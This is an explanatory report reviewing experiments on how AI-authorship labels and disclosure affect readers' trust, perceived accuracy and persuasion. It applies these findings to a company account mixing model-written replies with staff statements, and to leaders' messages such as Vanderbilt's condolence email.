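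A larger study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), did find a drop in perceived accuracy. It used a panel of 3,861 British adults recruited from randomly selected postal addresses, which should represent the public better than a panel of volunteers. In mid-2024 everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

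The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, the same average drop as if about one reader in six had rated the article a point lower and nobody else had changed their rating. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy and concern about misinformation in online news hardly changed.

The result on support is weaker evidence about persuasion than it looks. Wang and colleagues asked for opinions only after people had read the article, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no effect to weaken. Gallegos and colleagues measured support before and after, and their messages clearly persuaded people.

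### A label on true and false posts

In both of those experiments, the text was meant to be broadly accurate. Lin and Zhang tested whether a label helps readers tell true posts from false ones, and they report in *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026) that it made this harder. They had GPT-4 write eight short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four gave correct information about food safety or disease prevention, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. In the spring of 2024, 433 people in China rated all eight for credibility. Each post appeared at random either without a label or under a red notice that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

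The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.21 on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. The drop was larger among participants with more negative attitudes to AI. On one of the two topics, the notice still raised the credibility of the false posts among these participants, but by less.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold and unable to explain things well, which makes a true one less believable. The label may also simply have made readers less sure of their own judgment. That would push both sets of ratings towards the middle, because the researchers had used a pilot test to pick true posts that people found credible (above 3.5 out of 5) and false posts that they mostly didn't (between 1.5 and 2.5). The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations,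 and with only eight posts on health topics, it is weak evidence for a general rule that labels make falsehoods more believable.

### Trust in the author

None of these three studies measured trust in the author as a main outcome, and Lin and Zhang had removed the usernames from their posts. Joos and colleagues measured trust, but without labeling the posts. Before asking participants to guess who had written each LinkedIn post, they asked whether its author seemed knowledgeable, considerate of readers and honest, and whether the post was trustworthy. On the combined five-point scale, posts that a model had rewritten scored 0.016 higher than the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

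Undisclosed editing therefore did not lower the authors' ratings. One prompt told the model to insert an idea that wasn't in the original post, and those versions scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness than the ones the model had only refined. Readers could not know that the idea wasn't the author's. An operator that cares only about its ratings has little reason to label such a draft, since a label could at best leave them unchanged.

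In one study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but their opinion of the advice and their willingness to use it didn't change. In another experiment the survey describes, people judged arguments less persuasive when told that AI had written them. But such judgments are a poor substitute for measuring whether people change their minds, as Gallegos and colleagues did.

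### Why the results differ

No study covers all four outcomes, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreement:

| Study | Belief that AI wrote it | Perceived accuracy or credibility | Trust in the author | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 95% with the AI label, 31% with none | No significant change | Not a main outcome | No significant change |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Down 0.16 out of 5 | Not measured | No change in support, but no measurement beforehand |
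| Lin and Zhang | Not measured | Down 0.21 out of 5 for true posts, up for false ones | Not measured | Not measured |
| Joos and colleagues (no labels) | 43% of rewritten posts recognised | Not measured separately | No significant change after AI editing | Not measured |

The first two rows still conflict on accuracy, most likely because the labels were worded differently. Gallegos and colleagues called their model an expert. Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT, and acknowledge that they may partly have measured people's opinions of that product. Lin and Zhang's notice was red, began with "Attention" and said the content had been "detected", as if someone had done something wrong.

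"Made with AI" is more neutral than any of these, but it leaves readers to guess how much the AI did. Joos and colleagues divide AI's role in a post into four stages: helping to plan it, rewording a person's draft, adding ideas to the draft, and generating the whole text from a short instruction. Readers may assume the label means the last of these. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that traced distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. One creator LeeYouk interviewed didn't disclose using AI to fit magazine images to a layout, for fear that viewers would think the entire post was generated and scroll past.

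More detailed disclosure, as in X's November test, may not increase readers' trust. LeeYouk also cites a study of news articles in which detailed disclosures led people to check sources more often but trust the articles less, even though they had said they preferred the detail. That loss of trust is bad for a newspaper, but checking more and trusting less may be the right response for a reader about to act on an unreviewed reply.

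The topics mattered as well. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, to give a label the best chance of having an effect. Readers can weigh an argument about student athletes for themselves, but most can't check a claim about eye disease and have to rely on the cues they are given. A reply about a delivery date or a password is more like the health claim, but the customer will soon find out whether it was right.

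Familiarity with AI probably also affects how much a label lowers belief. Wang and colleagues first gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI, and 53% of that half said they had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure. The explanation reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. All three label experiments took place between March and July 2024, and far more people use these tools two years later, so the penalty may now be closer to 0.08. In the chatbot experiment of August 2026, nearly everyone remembered a plain AI notice, but it did not make the chatbot measurably less persuasive, which is consistent with a smaller penalty.

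### Whether to label routine replies

There is a good case for labelling the 960 unreviewed replies on the example account. Nearly all customers who notice the label would know a machine had answered, and at worst they would probably think the answers slightly less accurate. None of the experiments tested whether customers follow a company's instructions, but the study of AI-written advice suggests they would.

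A label won't protect customers from a wrong answer. Suppose a labelled reply gives the return period for a product as 60 days when it is 30. If labelled messages persuade as well as unlabelled ones, the customer will probably believe the reply and miss the deadline. An operator that labels its replies still needs to make sure they are accurate, for instance by having the software take return periods from the company's published policy.

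Nobody will set the label by hand 960 times a month, but software can. Typefully's *X Content Disclosures* announced that users of its scheduling tool could set X's label from the tool's editor, so the program that sends the replies could presumably set it on every one. The labelling needs to be reliable. If just 1% of the 990 posts that a model composed went out unlabelled, that would be about ten posts, as many as staff write in a month. Readers who took unlabelled posts for human-written ones would then be wrong about half of them.

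Customers can't tell from "Made with AI" that nobody at the company read a reply before it went out. The operator can have its software end each unchecked reply with "Automatic reply, not checked by staff.", which takes 38 characters. The 30 approved drafts can have X's label too, but they need a different line because somebody checked them. The ten staff statements need no AI label as long as staff write them without a model's help and leave out AI-edited pictures, which could lead X to add a label that staff can't remove.

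## What happens when readers know the posts are mixed: the Airbnb profile experiments

Once an operator labels some of its posts "Made with AI", readers know that the account is mixed and may wonder whether AI also wrote the unlabeled posts. Experiments with Airbnb profiles, news headlines and Instagram posts suggest that this can lower trust in posts that readers suspect and raise belief in unflagged posts.

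### Profiles with one supposed author

In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to imagine they were choosing a host on a site like Airbnb. Each participant read ten real host profiles, each 37 to 58 words long. An earlier study had ranked the profiles by how trustworthy people found them, and the researchers picked five from the top and five from the bottom.

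People had written all the profiles in this experiment and in the two that followed. The researchers varied only what participants believed about who wrote them. They told one group that the hosts had written their own profiles, and the other that an AI system had written every profile. The second group also watched a ten-second video of this invented system turning a Facebook page into a profile, and saw a reminder label on each profile.

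Participants rated each host from 0 to 100 on three statements: that the host kept a clean, safe and comfortable home, would care about the guest's needs, and would not intentionally harm, overcharge or scam the guest. The host's trust score was the average of the three ratings.

Labeling every profile as AI-written did not measurably lower the scores readers gave. The researchers recruited 527 people and kept 389 after checks on attention and data quality. Both groups gave an average score of 66.64, despite their different beliefs about who wrote the profiles. The measure could detect differences, since the five good profiles averaged 75.4 and the five poor ones 57.8.

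### Profiles with two supposed authors

In the second experiment, new participants read the same ten profiles, but the researchers told them that AI had written some and the hosts had written others, without saying which or how many. Before giving a trust score, participants rated each profile from 1 ("definitely human-written") to 6 ("definitely AI-generated"). The analysis covered 197 of the 286 people recruited.

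The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host, even though AI had written none of the profiles. For the five good profiles, each step up the six-point scale went with a trust score about 2.5 points lower, or 12.5 points from one end to the other. For the five poor profiles, the drop was only about 0.8 points a step. Jakesch and colleagues called this loss of trust in suspected hosts, which occurs when people believe a set of profiles is mixed, the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

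In this experiment, participants may have distrusted a host for another reason and then decided that the profile sounded artificial. The researchers therefore chose the profiles for the third experiment in advance. They had 80 people judge 100 other profiles and kept the 15 that seemed most AI-like and the 15 that seemed most human, all of about average trustworthiness. Each of 208 participants (from 323 recruited) rated five of each kind.

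A control group believed that hosts had written everything, and three groups believed that the set was mixed. One of these got no further help. Another saw "generated profile" above the AI-like texts and "regular profile" above the human-like ones. The last had to guess each profile's author before rating the host. The averages below follow from the regression results in the paper:

| What participants believed and saw | AI-like profiles | Human-like profiles | Difference |
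|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all of them | 71.1 | 69.3 | +1.8 |
| Mixed, no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | −1.3 |
| Mixed, both kinds labelled | 68.7 | 71.3 | −2.5 |
| Mixed, participants guessed first | 66.2 | 69.4 | −3.2 |

Compared with the control group, the difference in trust shifted against the AI-like profiles by 3.1 points in the unlabelled group, 4.4 in the labelled group and 5.0 in the group that guessed. All three shifts were statistically significant when the analysis accounted for some participants being more trusting than others, but the shift in the unlabelled group was not significant without that adjustment.

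These effects are modest on a 100-point scale, and it isn't clear that the suspected hosts in the unlabelled group lost anything. Their average was less than a point below the control group's, while the human-like profiles gained about two points, which could be due to chance. The fall is clearer among the guessers, who rated the AI-like profiles 4.9 points lower than the control group did. The researchers also excluded between a quarter and just over a third of the people they recruited for each experiment, partly because of their trust ratings, which is a weakness in a study of trust.

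The guessers gave hosts an average score of 78.3 when they considered the profile definitely human-written and 61.7 when they considered it definitely AI-generated. The score was already at its lowest level at 4 on the six-point scale, where a participant was only leaning towards AI.

### Why a mixture might matter

Jakesch and colleagues think that authorship matters to readers when it distinguishes one host from another. If only some hosts use AI, readers notice which ones did and draw large conclusions from it, but if every host uses the same tool, readers learn nothing about a host from knowing that AI wrote the profile. The difference persisted when labels showed participants the supposed author of every profile, so uncertainty about who wrote what doesn't seem to be the cause.

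Participants' comments suggest what they held against the suspected hosts. They rarely doubted the profiles' accuracy but often said the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity. Some resented the host for using the tool. One called this "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. The experiments did not test any of these explanations directly.

A larger study found a similar pattern in video. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026) showed 2,000 Americans short clips of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips were unaltered, some had retouched faces and virtual backgrounds, and others replaced the speaker with an animated avatar. About half the participants saw six clips of one type, and the rest saw two of each type.

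On a scale from 0 to 1, speakers with avatars scored 0.485 for trustworthiness when participants saw only avatars, and unaltered speakers scored 0.510 when participants saw only unaltered speakers. When participants saw all three types, the scores were 0.419 for speakers with avatars and 0.499 for unaltered speakers, a gap about three times as large. Although participants trusted the speakers with avatars less, they were no more likely to think those speakers were lying.

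This study replicates the idea behind the Airbnb experiments but uses a different method. Its avatars were obvious, and they changed the speakers' appearance but not their words. It also isn't fully independent of the 2019 study, because Hancock and Jakesch worked on both.

### From hosts to a company's account

Readers' ideas of what AI text looks like have presumably changed since 2019, when participants took bullet-style lists of irrelevant details as a sign of AI. In Jakesch's later experiments with Hancock and Naaman, readers' guesses about which text was AI-written were still unreliable. Joos and colleagues conclude that when readers distrust text that sounds like AI, they probably distrust the wrong text about as often as the right one.

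Joos and colleagues found no loss of trust in the AI-edited LinkedIn posts they tested. They suggest that the Replicant Effect occurs only when readers are actively asking who wrote a text, and participants weren't prompted to ask this until after they had rated trust. Still, 64% of participants said they had considered how much a post sounded like AI, and those who said so tended to rate the edited posts lower than the originals (a correlation of −0.18). Participants were asked about this after a task about spotting AI, which may have affected what they remembered.

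A traveller can distrust one Airbnb host and book with another, but all 1,000 posts on the example company's account carry the same name. A customer who thinks a reply is lazy may hold that against the company, and so against the staff statements too. None of the experiments tested this, and none used an account where a model writes 99% of the posts. Such an account is closer to the all-AI set, which did no harm. People who tag a chatbot expect a chatbot to answer, so the effect seems more likely on the 40 posts that don't answer anyone, because readers could think either a person or the model wrote them.

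### Implied truth and implied authenticity

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled posts. Researchers first showed this with fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued that a missing warning can mean either that nobody has checked a headline or that somebody checked it and found it true. Readers who allow for the second possibility should believe a headline without a warning a little more when other headlines have one.

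In the summer of 2017, researchers showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false ones carried the warning Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032 and raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning, whether true or false, by 0.011. The researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, and 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

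AI labels could have the same side effect, the implied authenticity defined earlier. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for it with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

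Both labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Among these unlabelled pictures, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for AI images, though the rise for AI images could have been due to chance. The study was too small to show whether the two rises really differ. If they do, most of the added belief was warranted, because it was in real photographs.

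Other studies differ on how much this matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that labels on AI images made people more likely to trust false content without a label. LeeYouk, describing what appears to be the same study, specifies that these false claims came with human-made images. The images were correctly left unlabelled, but people took the missing label as a sign that the claims were true. Staff can also write false statements, so the lack of an AI label on a post doesn't show that the post is true.

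By contrast, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found almost no overall effect in *It Works When It Works* (2025). They attribute this to two opposite reactions that roughly cancelled out. Seeing labelled images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic by comparison, but also made people more sceptical of images in general.

All of these AI-label studies used images, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names, so participants couldn't tell whether one operator was behind the posts. The inference may be stronger on a mixed account whose operator labels the posts, because people know that a platform's software misses things but may reasonably expect a company to know which of its own posts a model wrote.

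### The 48 replies without a label

Suppose the operator of the example account labels all 30 approved drafts but, because of a software fault, misses 5% of the 960 unreviewed replies. That leaves 48 generated replies without a label, alongside the ten staff statements. The share of unlabelled posts that staff wrote is:

> 10 ÷ (10 + 48) ≈ 17%

Before the operator introduced labels, a post picked at random had a 1% chance of being a staff statement. With labels, an unlabelled post has a 17% chance, so a reader who sees no label is right to think staff are more likely than before to have written it. David Rand, who worked on the headline study, made the same point to MIT News, calling the inference "actually perfectly rational". But a reader who treats 17% as certainty will attribute 48 replies to staff that nobody at the company read, nearly five for every real statement.

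How far the inference is justified depends on a number that readers don't have, the share of replies that the labelling misses:

| Replies missed | Unlabelled replies a month | Share of unlabelled posts by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | about 10 | 51% |
| 5% | 48 | 17% |
| 20% | 192 | 5% |
| All of them | 960 | 1% |

A missing label is good evidence of a human author only if the operator misses no more than about one AI reply a month. An operator that labels 95% of its AI replies would be doing well if the aim were only to warn people about those replies.

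The count overstates the problem in one way, because it ignores how many people would see each post. With the view figures assumed earlier, the 48 replies would get 4,800 views in total and the ten statements 50,000, so real staff statements would get 91% of the views of unlabelled posts. Most of the 48 replies would also appear below a customer's question, where readers may guess that software answered. But one of them could promise a refund or admit a fault, and a screenshot of it would show the company's name and no AI label.

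### Labels for the posts that people wrote

The operator could also label the staff statements. Pennycook and colleagues tested a similar approach with fact-check labels on 1,568 people who said they sometimes shared political content. They stamped "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines and, for one group, also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones. They explained the scheme to participants beforehand and asked which headlines they would consider sharing.

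Without stamps, participants would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. When only "FALSE" stamps were used, they would have shared 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, even though the instructions had said that unchecked headlines would also be unstamped. Explaining the scheme did not prevent the mistake, but adding "TRUE" stamps did. Participants were then slightly less willing to share an unstamped headline than people who had seen no stamps, presumably because it was now clear that nobody had checked it.

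On the example account, labelling the ten statements "Written by staff" would work like the "TRUE" stamp. The 48 replies that the AI labels missed would then have neither label, so readers would have no reason to trust them as they would staff posts. If an employee forgot to label a statement, readers might not recognise it as one, but that is safer than having them mistake a generated reply for a company statement.

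There is less evidence on labels that identify a human author. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing "Human-made" but did not test it. In the Airbnb experiment, the human-like profiles had an average trust score of 71.3 when labeled "regular profile" and 71.5 in the mixed set without labels, so the label did not increase trust in the hosts. However, "regular" is a vague way to indicate human authorship. A company that adds "Written by staff" also mainly wants readers to know whose statement it is.

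A label on a staff statement is also reliable only if the operator is honest. In the policy-message experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of the participants who saw an AI or human label believed it, although GPT-4o had written every message. If the two groups were about the same size, at least 89% of those who saw the false human label must have believed it. The "TRUE" stamps carried the name of an outside fact-checker, Snopes, whereas a company would be vouching for itself.

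In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, a small experiment, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Wrongly labelled faces produced a stronger signal of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees. But Mitrevska and colleagues had picked AI faces that an earlier group recognised as artificial, so participants had something to check the label against, which a two-sentence reply about a refund seldom offers.

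The operator's publishing software should therefore add "Written by staff" only to posts that an employee writes by hand and, as with signatures, remove the phrase from generated replies. No software rule would reliably detect an employee pasting in a model's draft and publishing it as a staff statement, so the operator would need to tell its staff that such a post needs the notice for approved drafts.

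## Statements in a leader's name: the chief-executive bot experiment and the cost of disclosure

When a chief executive or a dean signs a message, readers expect that person to have written it, or at least to have thought about it. A language model can now imitate a particular leader well enough to draft such messages, and whoever publishes them has to decide whether to disclose the AI's role. People who admit to using AI usually lose some trust, though less than people who are caught using it.

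### The Wade Test

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) studied whether employees could tell their chief executive's answers from those of a model trained to imitate him. They named the test after him and based it on the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can pass for a human. It should be harder for a machine to pass for a particular person among people who work for him.

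The company was a technology firm with 800 employees, according to *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking*, a blog post about the study. The researchers trained the model on the chief executive's internal and external messages, including emails and Slack conversations. They chose ten real questions from a pool of 148 for a recent "ask me anything" session with new hires, and put them to both the chief executive and the model. All 800 employees could guess who had written each answer, and 105 did. About 90% of those 105 had been at the company for at least three years.

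Volunteers correctly guessed whether the chief executive or the model wrote an answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 61% of the chief executive's own answers and 57% of the model's. They knew that some of the answers came from a model, so employees reading an ordinary company message would probably do worse.

Suppose the example account's chief executive wrote all ten staff statements, and a model trained in this way wrote the 30 approved drafts in the same voice. At the experiment's rates, employees would attribute about six of the ten statements and 13 of the 30 drafts to the chief executive. The model would have written about two-thirds of the posts they attributed to the chief executive.

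Employees rated answers as less helpful when they thought the model had written them, whoever the actual author was. That result alone could mean that employees attributed answers to the model because they found them unhelpful. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with members of the public, using chief executives' public statements and a model's imitations of them. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, sometimes wrongly, and people rated answers labelled as AI less helpful even when a chief executive had given them.

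A leader can therefore be penalized without having used AI. Employees wrongly judged 39% of the real chief executive's own answers to be AI-written.

Some leaders already use AI in this way. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated replica deliver a financial update, according to the business magazine Raconteur. In its survey of 1,000 UK workers, 43% said they felt deceived when senior leaders relied on AI-generated communications, and 25% viewed them positively. Leaders seem to expect this reaction. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) reports four studies with 2,507 participants, which found leaders reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees for them, mainly because they felt their role required them to show that they cared. They were most reluctant about sensitive issues. They were more willing to use a human assistant,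 so they didn't object to delegation in general.

### What admitting to AI use costs

The Wade Test measured opinions of an answer, whereas *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured trust in the person or organisation that had used the AI. Most experiments on labelled posts did not measure this trust. The paper's 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't.

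Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the researchers' university, that trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading, 18% for firms that disclosed AI use in their advertisements and 20% for graphic designers. Glessmer (2025), a university teacher who published notes on the paper, adds that students trusted the professor less than one who had passed the grading to a teaching assistant, which suggests that they minded the AI more than the delegation.

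Glessmer also quotes a finding that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI even less than they trusted an AI system that did the same task on its own. Schilke and Reimann think that readers expect a person in a certain role to do certain work, and that admitting to AI use suggests the person hasn't done it. If so, a label should reduce trust in the example account more on the 30 drafts, which appear as the company's own announcements, than on the 960 replies, where customers expect a machine.

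Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, saying that AI had only done the proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. A notice such as "A press officer checked and approved it" is still useful, but an operator shouldn't expect it to win back trust.

Other research suggests that the amount of AI used does matter. Anthony Coman of the University of Florida and Peter Cardon studied 1,100 professionals' views of managers who write with AI. AI could make managers' emails more professional, but regular use could undermine employees' trust, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. Cardon, quoted by USC Marshall, says there is "almost no penalty" when employees think a manager used AI for a little editing. When they think AI did most of the writing, they consider the manager uncaring and even incompetent.

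The two results are compatible if readers don't believe the softer wording. An employee who is convinced that the boss used AI only to fix some commas may not mind, but one who reads "AI was used for proofreading" may suspect that it did more. The length of the notice may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, found lower trust after a detailed disclosure but not after a single line. With so few readers, it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the short notice.

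In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a notice from the managing director dismissing a co-worker, a message most people would find hard to write. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. People who saw the disclosure also thought the director was less authentic and less committed to the job, and had a less typical way of working.

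The participants knew nothing else about the director, so the result may not apply to a leader employees have known for years. The penalty may also come from only part of an audience. In a separate study for the same paper, 130 people considered an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Seventy-six participants had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate, and 54 had none.

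### Vanderbilt's condolence email

In February 2023, shootings at Michigan State University killed three students and injured five others. On 16 February the equity, diversity and inclusion office at Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's school of education, emailed students about the shootings. The Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023) reported that the email called them a "tragic reminder of the importance of taking care of each other". Two administrators signed the email, and a note in small print near the end described the text as a "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model".

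Students objected as soon as the student newspaper, the *Vanderbilt Hustler*, reported the note. HuffPost reported that Laith Kayat, a final-year student whose sister attended Michigan State, saw "a sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The complaint was about effort, and nobody seems to have found a factual error in the email. Without the note, its phrases might have passed for ordinary university prose.

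The following evening, associate dean Nicole Joseph apologised to the college and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment", according to Perrotta's report in the *Hustler*, *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*. BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* reported that two associate deans stepped back from their duties while the university reviewed what had happened.

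The office volunteered the information, but the note was easy to miss, and many people must have learned of it from the newspaper. To them it probably felt more like exposure, so this may not be a case of honesty being punished. The word "paraphrase" was also unclear. Staff may have reworded the model's text or only trimmed it, and most people took the note to mean that ChatGPT had written the email.

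A clearer note in larger type would have removed the suspicion that the office was hiding something, but it wouldn't have answered Kayat's objection to using a model for this message at all.

### Whether blame moves to the model

Two people had signed the Vanderbilt email, and the criticism and consequences fell on the staff, not the AI model. In some experiments, however, people shift part of the responsibility from a person to an AI.

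Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, studied conversations in which an AI system helped with the messages. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The study had 113 student participants, and the AI contributed "smart replies", according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. When a conversation went wrong, participants gave the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given their human partner.

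That is good evidence that blame can shift to the software, but the setting was very different from a company's public account. A student chatting with one other person may feel that the software interfered with both of them. The operator of a company account chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides whether anyone checks the output, so readers have less reason to see the operator as a fellow victim of the software.

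How a company describes an AI may affect how much blame shifts from people to the AI. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an "employee", managers assigned nine percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and eight points more to the AI. The managers also found 18% fewer errors. They were judging work inside a company, but readers might react similarly to a headline in which a chatbot "apologises", as Grok did in January 2026.

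Writers who use a model may also feel less responsible. Joos and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length AI suggestions improved people's writing and productivity but left them feeling less ownership of the text. An employee who approves 30 drafts a month could easily come to feel the same way, and then check them less carefully.

None of these experiments tested whether readers hold an organisation less responsible for a public statement when they think a model wrote it. That probably depends on what they are holding it responsible for. If a company leaks its customers' data, using a model to write the apology gives nobody a reason to blame the company less for the leak. But some readers may well blame the model for a mistake in the apology itself. A named person's signature, as at Vanderbilt, should make this less likely.

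### Less credit for an apology

An apology is partly evidence that the person making it has thought about the harm and is willing to admit it, which takes some effort and embarrassment. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested how an AI label affects that evidence in two studies in which 399 people read about imagined situations.

In the first study, participants thought that an unlabelled apology revealed more about the sender's warmth than one labelled as AI-assisted, and that an unlabelled message of blame revealed more about the sender's coldness than a labelled one. In the second study, participants rated senders of AI-assisted thanks and apologies as significantly less warm than senders who had written without AI. This drop did not appear for boasts or messages of blame.

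The label therefore led readers to infer less about the sender from the message, whether flattering or unflattering. Someone who uses AI to apologise gets less credit for the apology, but using AI to send a harsh message doesn't make the sender seem any colder. An operator would lose most by labelling posts meant to show regret.

Cardon's research similarly found that employees tolerate routine messages written by AI but judge managers more harshly for using it in performance reviews, persuasive writing or sympathy emails. The Vanderbilt email was among the least routine messages a university office is likely to send.

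An experiment with a fictional company in a crisis tested something closer to a corporate apology. Participants found the company's response less credible when the researchers labelled it as AI-written, PsyPost reported. Most participants were university students, and the researchers acknowledged that their label may have been more explicit than one a real public relations office would use. They also didn't measure trust, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the company less or only doubted its statement.

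The operator can avoid both the penalty for disclosure and the risk of concealment by having a person write apologies and condolences. On the example account, these are some of the ten statements a month that staff already write, and giving them to a model would save an hour or two of someone's time. The decision is harder for the 30 drafts, where a model saves more work and readers care less about sincerity.

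### Whether concealment costs more

Joos and colleagues found no loss of trust from AI editing that readers hadn't been told about, so an operator that reads only the results on disclosure might decide to say nothing. The usual reply is that silence damages trust more than disclosure does if the truth comes out. Schilke and Reimann's experiments support this: trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. Ober quotes Schilke calling exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

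Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested both disclosing and not disclosing AI use in an organisation's posts. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on topics such as hearing loss and strep throat. Two groups saw posts labelled as generated or edited by AI, a third saw a statement that no AI was involved, and a fourth saw no notice. A fifth group also saw no notice, but after rating the posts they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for messages like these and decided not to disclose it. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts.

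The table compares the two ways of learning about the AI with not learning about it. The trustworthiness figures are estimates that assume groups of about the same size.

| When people learned of the AI | Credibility of the posts, out of 7 | Trustworthiness of the CDC, out of 7 | Answers right in a quiz on the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With each post | 0.18 lower | About the same | About 76%, down from 79% |
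| After all four posts | No effect, because they had already rated them | About 0.5 lower | No effect, because they had already answered |

Early disclosure made the posts a little less effective but did not harm the agency's reputation. Late disclosure harmed the reputation instead, and by a much larger amount. Long and colleagues overstate the effect on the quiz when they describe it as 17% less learning. In their regression, the odds of a correct answer fell by 17%, which is a drop of about three percentage points, since people got 79% right on average.

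The half-point loss probably also overstates how much exposure damages trust. People in the late group read an accusation of deliberate secrecy immediately before they rated the CDC, while people in the early groups had seen only a badge and a short line in each post's caption. The researchers also measured trust only once, immediately afterward, so nobody knows how much of the loss would have remained a month later.

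A notice with the wording "edited by AI" did no better than one with "generated by AI", which fits Schilke and Reimann's failure to find a harmless phrase. Stating that no AI was involved did not make the posts significantly more credible than omitting a notice, so a "Written by staff" label may bring an operator little extra trust.

Even if exposure always costs more than disclosure, concealment can still be the cheaper choice for an operator that cares only about trust. What matters is how likely exposure is. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30%, the second figure being invented. Then concealment costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%:

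> 18 ÷ 30 = 60%

In the CDC experiments, by contrast, early disclosure hardly reduced trust in the agency, so even a small chance of exposure would make concealment worse for its reputation. The results may differ from Schilke and Reimann's because people already had an opinion of the CDC, while many of Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging strangers. An established company is probably more like the CDC in this respect, and a new company more like a stranger.

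For a mixed account, the chance of exposure also grows with every post. If each undisclosed draft independently has a 1% chance of being discovered, and the account posts 30 such drafts a month, the chance that at least one is discovered is 26% in the first month and 97% within a year. Announcements are often long enough for an AI detector to work well, and a single employee who talks to a reporter could expose all the drafts. Readers who learn about one hidden draft may doubt the ten statements that staff did write.

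Requiring every operator to disclose wouldn't prevent the loss of trust, since Schilke and Reimann found it whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They warn that without strong enforcement, operators who obeyed the rule would lose readers' trust, while those who ignored it would keep that trust until they were caught.

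## Two legal tests: California asks about the account, the EU about each output

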